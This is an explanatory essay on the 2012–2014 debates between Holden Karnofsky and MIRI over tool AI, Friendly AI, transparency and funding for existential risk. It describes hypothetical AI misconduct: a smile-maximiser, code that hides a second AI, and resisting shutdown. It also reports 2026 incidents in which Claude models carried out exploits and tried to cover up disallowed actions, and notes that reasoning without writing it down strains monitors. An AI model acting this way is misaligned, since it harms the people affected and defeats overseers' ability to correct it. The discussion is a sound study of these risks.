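# Holden Karnofsky's 2014 strategy conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on MIRI

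## The people, the organisations and the 2012 critique

In January 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studied how to make very capable artificial intelligence safe, published edited transcripts of two conversations with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The first was about MIRI's research and whether anyone could work out how to make advanced AI safe before it existed. The second was about whether a donor does more good by paying for malaria nets or by reducing risks to humanity's long-term future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI took part in both. By then they and Karnofsky had been arguing in public for more than a year and a half, and much of the discussion goes back to a long critique of MIRI that Karnofsky posted in May 2012.

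### GiveWell, Good Ventures and MIRI

Karnofsky was GiveWell's co-founder and co-CEO. He and another former hedge-fund analyst had started it in 2007 with what The Chronicle of Philanthropy called the "brash idea" that they could identify the world's best charities. GiveWell at first kept to a few areas such as international aid. It then set up GiveWell Labs, a project open to any cause, with a new foundation called Good Ventures as its partner. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, introduced the couple behind the foundation, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who meant to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes. In November 2013 Good Ventures granted GiveWell $675,000 for research on subjects that ranged from malaria to geoengineering. Karnofsky's opinion of a cause could therefore steer far more money than GiveWell's own budget. (GiveWell Labs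 later became Open Philanthropy, and is now Coefficient Giving.)

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and in 2014 he was a research fellow there. Muehlhauser joined in September 2011 and became executive director two months later. The organisation was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, so it appears as "SI" in the texts of 2012. MIRI (2013) explained that it changed its name because Singularity University had bought its conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations' names were easy to confuse. MIRI had also handed its rationality training courses to a separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality, and now did only research.

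### The May 2012 post

On its blog, GiveWell (2010) called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but it did not think MIRI was a strong opportunity for donors. Readers kept asking for an evaluation, and Karnofsky (2012) posted one on the forum Less Wrong, titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

He began with MIRI's case as he understood it. In the next 20 to 100 years someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. The version that worried MIRI would do this work vastly better than people. Such an AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and will act to maximise that score. Humans will not be able to stop it. Humans value only a tiny subset of the things an AI might pursue, so a carelessly chosen function will almost certainly lead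 to something like extinction. MIRI therefore wanted a theory of Friendly AI, its term for highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay so as the AI improves itself.

Karnofsky's opening objection was that an AGI built on this theory would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that MIRI had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, and that MIRI then switched the machine on. He put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter, on how cryptographers with decades of practice still prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their formal definition of security. An AGI could go wrong in more ways. The programmers might fail to capture the values they had in mind, or they might capture them perfectly and find that the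 values are catastrophic in some way nobody foresaw. Or the utility function might be fine but the AI's model of the world flawed, with no sign of the flaw until the AI has changed much of the world.

Karnofsky had no tight argument for the 90%. It rested on an intuition that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and MIRI's plan seemed to allow no experiments before the decisive one. He acknowledged that this alone shows only that Friendliness theory would reduce the danger less than MIRI hoped. To conclude that MIRI was making things worse, he also had to argue that there was a safer way to build an AGI.

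### Tool AI

Karnofsky proposed what he called tool AI, software that works out and displays options but leaves the action to people. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps has no goal that depends on what the user does next, so tricking the user would serve no purpose.

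Karnofsky had worked the idea out a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and MIRI supporter, in a phone call and a run of emails. In an email of 18 May 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) have a short piece of pseudocode for a "Google Maps AGI". The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule U. It has a fixed body of data D and a fixed list A of possible actions. For each action *a* it predicts the outcome, P(*a*, D), scores that outcome with U, and keeps the action with the highest score so far. In mathematical notation it finds

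*a** = argmax U(P(*a*, D)), over all *a* in A,

and then it reports *a**, with tools that let the user look at the predicted consequences. An agent would run the same search and then carry out *a**. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function P had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he pictured it as human prediction copied into faster hardware.

Tallinn worried about that function because a machine able to predict the world might need to gather resources to answer a hard question. He asked what would guarantee that the calculation had no side effects. Karnofsky replied that people consider actions all the time without performing them, and that P could be a plain calculation. Tallinn also pointed out that the tool could easily be turned into an agent. A trivial "master" program could keep asking it which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen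 in the atmosphere, and then send them. He added that rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human.

Karnofsky granted that the tool would be dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, since its owner could ask it for superweapons, but he thought such an owner would have no use for Friendliness research anyway. The notation helps explain why neither man persuaded the other. Tool and agent differ only in the final instruction, so the dangerous step is easy to leave out, as Karnofsky stressed, but somebody else could just as easily put it back.

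By late June, Tallinn and Karnofsky had reduced their dispute to a probability. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that, barring other disasters, the first AGI would be such a tool, would have no side effects and would never help anyone build a different kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of this below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky replied that Tallinn's description of his position was not exactly right, but perhaps close enough.

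In the 2012 post, Karnofsky answered the replies he had heard most often. Some people expected AGI to come from software rewriting itself, and he said that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. If the AI needed more data, it could report this and let people decide what to do. He also argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would not slow down to apply Friendliness theory, so the remedy in that case was security. A tool-AGI might also help with MIRI's own problem, because researchers could test a utility function by reading the tool's prediction of what an AI would do with it.

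### The remaining complaints

Karnofsky also objected that MIRI's reasoning needed too many things to be true at once. He argued that Friendliness theory would matter only if AGI arrived suddenly in a world much like the present one. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would first change the world, or the study of AI, so much that earlier theory would be useless, and he had told Tallinn that MIRI's work was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also doubted that intelligence and Friendliness would prove to be separate properties. His example was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, whose developers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical or irrelevant. In that case, MIRI's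 work would most likely have no effect, and any effect it did have would be to increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation. He thought MIRI had published an enormous amount without clearly answering any of these objections, and it had few impressive endorsements. Its supporters considered themselves unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back that up and little effort to test it. Staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and training than on AI. And in 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from MIRI, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year.

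Some supporters told him that none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high that MIRI deserved money if there was even a chance it was right. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff leads someone to act. If a gift has one chance in a trillion of saving 10^20 lives, its expected value is a hundred million lives, which is more than any ordinary charity can match, even if the one-in-a-trillion figure is a poorly supported guess. He rejected this reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at MIRI did too. He did consider reducing catastrophic risks a promising cause, and suggested that donors committed to it put their money in a fund for later use. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised reply from MIRI.

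### MIRI's replies

Muehlhauser had seen a draft, and Karnofsky printed his reaction at the top of the post. Muehlhauser thought the complaints were either "correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or wrong in ways that MIRI had never clearly explained, and he put the one about tool AI in the second group. In the comments he listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, MIRI had no strategic plan and no working donor database, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Now it had all the basics, three or four people watched the bank accounts, and more peer-reviewed papers were due in 2012 than in all earlier years together. Another commenter credited better funding for the improvement. Muehlhauser disagreed, conceding that the organisation he led, which prided itself on rationality, had lacked "general rationality". Many of the fixes, he wrote, cost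 almost nothing and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

In June, Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that building a planning machine, whether it acts or only advises, requires people who can read a mathematical design and see what it would do in the world. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal specification of an ideal learning agent. Someone with the right training can see from the equations that AIXI would seize control of its own reward signal. MIRI wanted to assemble a team of such people, and it would need mostly the same team for a tool as for an agent.

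Next Yudkowsky went through the pseudocode. He argued that no program can check every possible action, and that even Google Maps does not check every route. A program has to use shortcuts, so its answer depends on them as well as on the scoring rule. Karnofsky had named four steps, which were understanding the user, modelling the world, searching for a plan and explaining it, without saying how any of them would work. Explanation alone is hard, because a chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. Scoring plans on how well the user understands them creates another problem, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a commenter's example: a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the machine replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

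He answered the charge of neglect by noting that tool AI had not struck John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or I. J. Good as the obvious answer, and that the leading textbook did not mention it in its three and a half pages on AI risk. He added that most software does not advise people. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He concluded that the world needs full-time specialists who can compare such designs, much as it needs specialists in effective giving.

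Yudkowsky questioned the 90% chance of disaster, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He wrote that human values are complicated, but only finitely so. He agreed that proof alone guarantees nothing, and that most of the safety comes from proving the right thing.

The reply exposes serious problems with the pseudocode but doesn't settle the comparison between tools and agents. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but he objected to the idea that anyone could see this without specialist work. Karnofsky tried to make the issue more precise in the comments. He proposed taking a workable version of AIXI, having it print its plan instead of acting, questioning it about the consequences, and adjusting it until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's equations can express goals only about its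 own sensory input. Nobody yet knew how to give such a system a goal about the outside world, even in a toy universe with unlimited computing power, so the printed plan would be for the wrong goal.

In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, published in July, Muehlhauser (2012) addressed the complaint about too many assumptions. He wrote that a Friendly AI team would not blindly pursue one approach, since part of its expertise would be judging which research was likely to be overtaken by later developments. He designated three texts, totalling 13,940 words, as MIRI's authorised response.

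### The two transcripts

The 2013 and 2014 conversations are easy to confuse because MIRI published both in January 2014, two weeks apart, and presented both as being about strategy.

| | MIRI's research | Existential risk and giving |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 27 October 2013 | 16 January 2014 |
| Published | 13 January 2014 | 27 January 2014 |
| Participants | Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei | Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser |
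| Length | 62 pages | 41 pages |
| Summary by | Steinhardt, with Yudkowsky's own wording of his side | Karnofsky, edited by Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky |

Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Amodei, who had also been on the 2011 call with Tallinn, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Neither took part in the January conversation. Karnofsky had called the October meeting. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he explains that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, though he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

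MIRI recorded and transcribed much of the October conversation, then edited and paraphrased it for clarity and brevity and to keep some material private. It treated the January recording in the same way. Quotations from either published text may therefore differ from what the person said.

The January conversation also began with a confusion over terms that had affected the whole debate. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) explains that Karnofsky took "existential risk" to mean an event that would wipe out the human race almost at once. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser meant anything that makes humanity fall far short of its potential, which includes surviving on Earth but never settling space. Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of unprecedented worldwide damage, whether or not humanity would survive it. Yudkowsky says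 in the full transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) that he had only just learned which phrase to search for to find Karnofsky's views.

MIRI and Karnofsky also recorded conversations on transparent research analyses and on the indirect, or "flow-through", effects of doing good. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) continued the conversation by email, discussing the value of the far future.

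## Could Friendly AI be worked out before advanced AI existed?

Karnofsky opened the October 2013 meeting by asking what MIRI was working on and why. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky answered that civilisation was not dealing with AI safety and he did not expect this to change, so MIRI intended to do the work itself. He had little hope of handing results to an unknown AGI project 30 years later, because a project able to use them would have to worry about safety far more than any existing one did and design its whole system accordingly. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted the program to work. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which no one who had thought about safety from the beginning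 would build.

Amodei asked whether this requirement extended to an AI's individual parts. Suppose that in 10 or 20 years Google released a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, which had learned statistically, much like a neural network. He asked whether a Friendly AI could include it. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided that people understood the learning algorithm fairly well and that the part only formed beliefs. A part that nobody understood would make him much more nervous. He also worried about parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that decide how the AI rewrites itself. A team that began with a Friendly design would have some freedom in how it built the individual parts, but he doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to a large existing system. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, where the more technical research people did on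 safety, the later they could add safety to a system. Building it in from the start would take the least research, but someone would have to persuade AI developers to do it.

### Past behaviour and the smile example

Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky said he trusted them for what they covered. If every draw from a barrel is independent and a thousand draws produce no failure, he would trust the next draw too. But an AI that passes its tests in simulation faces different conditions in the real world, so the tests are draws from a different barrel. A superintelligence would face conditions that no earlier version had met.

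The AI would also rewrite itself, and any rewrite could permanently change its goals. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Yudkowsky therefore wanted something close to a proof at the centre of the system. He thought formal logic described the outside world badly, so the theorems would be about the AI's own reasoning and would show that successive rewrites did not each add a new chance of error.

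His example of the danger was an AI whose real goal is smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get people to smile only by making them happy. Its programmers see this work 10,000 times and conclude that they have built a machine that makes people happy. Later the AI becomes able to produce smiling faces directly and, with its goal unchanged, covers everything with them.

Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei pointed out that to make real people smile, the system would need a detailed model of what causes smiling, and he found it strange that anyone would pair such a model with so crude a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face, and that it was the programmers who had misunderstood, because they had only a record of what the AI had done. Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, so an AI too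 rigid to cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei also thought that many potentially world-ending AIs might first make some disabling mistake about the world. Yudkowsky accepted that safety and competence go together to some extent, since an AI has to work in order to be safe, but he said that an AI could work without being safe.

He explained the asymmetry by asking whether "reality bites back". If a fault makes an AI believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the fault. But no prediction fails when a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, so the other nine tenths get no signal that the change is a mistake. He expected only 10% of the work on Friendly AI to go into getting the goal right, or rather the "meta-utility function" from which the AI could learn the goal. The other 90% would go into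 building the rest of the AI so that the goal survived self-improvement.

Steinhardt agreed that specifying goals was a real problem, but he expected developers to have good commercial reasons to solve it. Programs could already watch a person drive and infer how strongly the driver preferred smooth road to bumpy or slippery road. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky believed that would still be true in 30 years. He expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction. He also doubted that an AI would form a concept of what people really want just by learning to predict them. He thought it would learn what gets people to agree, which includes every trick that fools them. Steinhardt replied that the AI would probably have the concept, perhaps as one of a thousand similar ones, but that nothing would connect it to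 the AI's actions.

Some of this could be tested once language models existed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. He argued that MIRI had considered it hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can, and that people would soon be able to get such a function simply by asking a model. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of them. But he thought MIRI should be more optimistic, since one of two difficult problems now looked easier.

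Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was shaping its preferences. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such good language ability so early, but he did not see how it solved a major part of the problem. Another reply was that a program that phones a random number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short, and would not make AI safe. A defender of Barnett's view responded that a person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context, while a language model can be part of the AI's own reasoning.

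The 2013 transcript supports Yudkowsky's account of his main argument, because the AI in his smile example understands people perfectly. It also supports Barnett's complaint that MIRI had expected more trouble along the way. Commercial AI did not stay well below human levels of abstraction, and within ten years companies were routinely training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. None of this shows that what a model has learned about human values will still govern its behaviour once it has new options, which is the concern the smile example was meant to illustrate.

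### Waiting for better tools

Karnofsky interrupted to say that the others all seemed to assume someone would give an AI a utility function to maximise. He expected many opportunities for testing and discovery before anyone was in that position. He thought the philosophical problems would need solving, but that "the correct laboratory is the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI", and in 2013 there was only pure theory. When Yudkowsky took him to believe that Friendly AI was fairly easy, Karnofsky said he believed the opposite. He put the odds of success without better AI to help at basically zero, and thought that even if such help made the problem orders of magnitude easier, it might still be almost impossibly hard.

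According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Yudkowsky objected that AI might develop faster than people would like and be harder to control, so that nobody would have the time or ability to use much better tools by the time they existed. He also said it was unclear whether an AI could be extremely helpful with these problems and still be safe.

Much of the conversation was about what such a helper would look like. Steinhardt described a system that turns a question in English into a formal query, looks up the answer and reports it. Yudkowsky thought people could build a question-answerer without goals, but that doing so would take 50 years longer than building Friendly AI. He expected AI systems to help design their successors, and he asked how a system without goals could have design goals. Amodei and Steinhardt replied that programmers already had help from compilers and proof assistants.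 Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's tool AI to a superintelligence that does not know about the number 17. He thought people could build one of those too, given 200 years.

He also doubted that people could check the plans. Suppose users ask an AI for the code to run a protein laboratory that will cure malaria. The code contains the seed of another AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", because creating a second AI is an effective way to cure malaria. The first AI's explanation is too hard to follow, but people are dying of malaria, so the users run the code. Amodei answered that they could ask for predictions as well. A world with an unconstrained second AI would soon look very different from a world without one, and the forecast would make this obvious. Yudkowsky said that would work unless somebody had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead, thinking that this made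 it safer.

Amodei suggested limiting how much an AI remembers between steps, so that it has fewer chances to manipulate its users over time. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI designs a wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the aircraft to fit, whatever made it manipulative the first time will do so again. He compared these proposals to whack-a-mole. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to do certain things, such as avoiding shutdown, and a rule that blocks one way of doing them leaves many others.

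Amodei and Steinhardt were closer to the truth about what would come first. Systems that answer questions in ordinary English arrived long before any theory of Friendly AI. But companies then turned the same kind of model into agents that write and run code and operate other software, much as Tallinn had warned Karnofsky in 2011. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. In some of these cases, according to Anthropic's assessment in September 2026, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real.

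Karnofsky's laboratory now exists, since researchers can examine and experiment on capable AI systems. AI is also improving some of the tools, including formal software verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists research on how language models are making such verification feasible at a much larger scale. In 2014, Muehlhauser hoped that such methods would one day protect an AI's core decision-making.

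Better AI arrived before the theory, as Karnofsky wanted. It is less clear whether people can trust it with safety research, since the behaviour Lindsey describes includes a system's attempts to hide what it has done.

### Why transparency mattered so much

Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". If people can read an AI's goals and plans, the programmers in the smile example see that its goal is smiles, and the malaria researchers see the second AI. Testing and supervision can then do much of what Yudkowsky wanted from theory. Without that transparency, people can judge the AI only by its past behaviour.

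Karnofsky distinguished how hard transparency would be from how much developers would want it. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about both. In his view, AI researchers looked first for algorithms that worked, then tried to interpret them, and used them anyway if that was too hard. For a book chapter with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he had invented an ethical problem in which a bank's opaque loan program rejects black applicants even though the bank has forbidden it to consider race. He was surprised when, as he recalled it, something like this really happened. Steinhardt thought that understanding and performance advanced together, because researchers have to debug their systems. Amodei asked whether the gap was really so large, given that researchers already seemed to value transparency more than they had 20 years earlier. Yudkowsky said it was about as large as the gap between ordinary charities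 and charities designed first to be transparent to GiveWell and only second to be effective.

He was too optimistic in one respect. He thought neural networks that nobody understood had "lost", but Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Modern AI consists largely of such networks. One commenter replying to Barnett called deep learning "incredibly opaque" and considered its success major bad news for safety. The commenter saw a smaller piece of good news in language models, because English sentences that people could read might become central to an AI's thinking.

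Developers did come to rely on reading models' written reasoning. Lindsey, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, the company Amodei now runs, reports growing concern that this will become less useful, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability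 researchers had made a similar change a year earlier, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

In 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. It has been harder than they expected, but partial transparency is still useful, especially for investigating incidents.

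### A small team or an academic field

Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for MIRI and needed to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working independently. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years before. Muehlhauser also worried about secrecy, because what people learned about Friendly AI could help someone else build an unsafe AGI. The argument puzzled him, though, since engaging academics was a large part of his job. Karnofsky thought MIRI should spend more time talking to people who actually worked on AI, and Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem.

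Yudkowsky doubted academics because people kept bringing him theories of Friendly AI without having asked how the theories could fail, a question anyone in computer security would ask. Karnofsky replied that self-criticism was standard in established fields, and that people said foolish things about Friendly AI because they had not thought about it for long. He thought academics lacked cause neutrality, the habit of choosing a problem by how much good working on it would do, but that they would do good work on Friendly AI if something else drew them to it.

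Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's argument was circular. Yudkowsky's evidence that he could do something others could not came entirely from Friendly AI, and whether people should think about Friendly AI his way was part of what they were debating. Amodei asked for an example from another field. Yudkowsky mentioned computer security, but experts in that field already have the skill. He said he was not claiming any special talent, only reporting what he saw, and that he would change his mind if the National Security Agency turned out to have a large and successful Friendly AI project. The objection greatly weakens his case that academics could not do the work, but not his observation that hardly any of them were trying.

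MIRI's choice of problems caused more confusion. The best known was the Löbian obstacle, named after Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove that its own proofs are always correct could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. This is a problem for an AI that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and that is building a successor which follows the same rule. The AI has to prove that the successor's proofs are trustworthy, but it can't if both use the same formal system. It can approve a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

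Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered this obstacle a barrier to safe AI. Yudkowsky said, as he had several times before, that it might never come up in a real AI. MIRI worked on it because it was a precise example of something nobody knew how to do, and it gave other people a way to start thinking about how an AI could reason about itself. Very few parts of the Friendly AI problem were clear enough to hand to anyone else. Yudkowsky estimated that stating the obstacle had been about half the work. Amodei thought a plain-English description and a good argument for its importance would have been enough.

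Steinhardt was more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a utility function it did not start with. Yudkowsky offered another problem: design an AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks but does not put its hand in the way when someone reaches for its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed having the AI maximise its score subject to a fixed rule that it shuts down whenever it receives a signal. He conceded that such an AI would still try to stop the person from sending the signal. He considered the full problem important but thought researchers should solve several others first.

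Steinhardt and Muehlhauser spoke again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI (2014) summarised their conversation. Steinhardt thought MIRI's work on decision theory was unlikely to be relevant to AI safety. He recommended working on how to turn properties that people want into formal requirements. He also recommended presenting safety as a matter of reliable autonomous systems, which would not require researchers to accept MIRI's views about superintelligence. Muehlhauser was sympathetic, and thought that automatically generating programs from specifications might be more useful than decision theory. But he said he had learned from MIRI's workshops that people who treated its problems as mathematical puzzles could work all day without producing anything useful for Friendly AI.

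MIRI later lost confidence in the research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. "Alignment" was its newer name for much of what it had called Friendly AI. It continued to support some technical work, but its top priority was now public communication and policy, aimed at an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Its Agent Foundations team, which did the kind of theoretical work MIRI had defended in 2013, left at the end of June 2024 to continue independently. According to *MIRI updates* on Less Wrong, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, had become more pessimistic about such work as AI advanced.

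This supports Karnofsky's view that the problem was too hard for a small group of theorists, and equally supports Yudkowsky's fear that time would run out. MIRI also moved towards Karnofsky's view on politics. At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky had said that it was not that hard to get powerful people to act on a dangerous technology, while Yudkowsky thought governments could just about understand the dangers of biotechnology but not those of AI. By 2024, MIRI had more hope in governments than in its own field.

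## Whether to fund malaria nets or existential-risk work

In January 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed whether a donor who shared MIRI's fears about AI might still do more good by giving to something else. Their usual example of an ordinary good cause was the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity that GiveWell had recommended.

### One term with two meanings

In the transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues, Karnofsky began by drawing a curve on a whiteboard of living standards and human control over the environment, which stayed flat for most of history and then shot up. He accepted for the sake of argument that the far future is worth an enormous number of lives and that people will reach it by keeping the curve rising until they settle other stars. Because the rise is recent and nobody really knows what caused it, he thought any disaster of unprecedented size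 might end it for good. He cared much less about whether the disaster could kill everyone, and he considered most claims about that guesswork.

Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's expansion is ninety times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic but thought the chances of extinction were generally very low. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a big slice for catastrophe and a sliver for extinction, and Yudkowsky didn't disagree with them.

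Much of this dispute came from confusion over terms, because the lasting decline Karnofsky feared already counted as an existential risk for MIRI. According to MIRI, this confusion took up much of the first nine pages. Yudkowsky pointed out that sudden extinction was only one of four categories in the paper that originally defined existential risk. After that, they found that their views on climate change were similar. The small chance of a collapse with no recovery was what mattered for the far future, and such extreme outcomes were why GiveWell was interested in geoengineering.

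### Doing good without a long-range plan

Yudkowsky then drew a path to the stars that forks between "business as usual" and "something weird happens". He thought that the people most worried about existential risk expected both the disasters and the successes to come through something weird, such as self-improving AI. If so, keeping today's economy growing would not be enough. Karnofsky did not expect smooth growth either. He drew the future as a series of steps and said that one of them was probably AGI. Yudkowsky replied that his concern was how much warning people would have, not the shape of the curve. New products usually start out expensive and spread as the price falls, so people can see them coming, but AI or an engineered virus might arrive without that warning.

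Muehlhauser suggested that they disagreed about how much anyone can work out about the future, and Karnofsky called this the main disagreement. Karnofsky thought people had made progress mostly by doing things that were good in themselves, without knowing where these would lead. He said the track record of visualising the future was "really bad" and that of doing good was "really good". He looked for unusually big opportunities to help, because some might turn out like the steam engine, which changed civilisation in ways its builders did not foresee. He also wanted to investigate every likely source of disruption. His job was to advise a philanthropist on many options, which gave him a reason not to stake everything on one.

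Yudkowsky described how Karnofsky's approach might play out. Donors eliminate malaria, then improve government in Africa, and eventually the whole world reaches the living standards of rich countries. There are more nonprofits, some of which study strange risks. Then one night an AI undergoes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI, and by the next day it has turned the Earth into something of little value.

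Karnofsky thought that a richer world would be less likely to let this happen. He said that MIRI existed because of modern wealth, and that 20 years earlier he would have had far less chance of starting anything like GiveWell. He also said that Bill Gates might have been working on global catastrophes if Africa's health problems had been less severe. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries had grown little while attention to intelligence explosions went from nothing to something. But he was thinking of stagnant median incomes in the United States, and he conceded the point when Karnofsky asked why medians mattered.

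Yudkowsky also doubted that society had become better at handling strange emergencies. The physicist Leó Szilárd had understood early that nuclear weapons were possible and arranged for Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky thought that a similar letter would never reach President Obama. Karnofsky replied that many more institutions, and many more people with money and free time, could now notice such problems. Yudkowsky would have expected that too, but he wondered whether anyone could see it happening, and both men offered only anecdotes.

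### "Astronomical Waste" and neglectedness

Karnofsky still supported spending on existential risk. He called it a great opportunity and said there was "not nearly enough funding there". When Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI, he answered, "less than Good Ventures has". He did object to the way many people arrived at the cause, often through a philosophy paper by Nick Bostrom.

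In that paper, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each of its roughly 10^13 stars supported 10^10 people, the total would be 10^23, and every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Developing technology faster would reduce that loss, but preventing extinction matters far more because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses very little compared with never settling them at all. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that for standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

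Karnofsky complained that people cited the paper "Astronomical Waste" as proof that they should work directly on existential risk, without asking whether the problem was neglected. If governments and charities were already doing everything useful, more money would achieve little, however high the stakes. He tentatively guessed that existential risk was neglected, but he wanted to compare it with other causes before relying on that guess.

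Yudkowsky agreed that the reasoning Karnofsky described "can't possibly be right". He said a sane world would divide its giving among many causes, and past some point the next dollar would do more good at the Against Malaria Foundation than on existential-risk work. He had recently applied the same principle when MIRI's fundraiser did better than the Center for Applied Rationality's, writing on Facebook that the next dollar was worth more at the Center. But he doubted that Bostrom had made this mistake, and when he reread the paper over lunch, everything in it seemed correct to him. He conceded that everyone would now wish for a caveat that charities explicitly focused on existential risk are not necessarily the best way to improve humanity's chances today.

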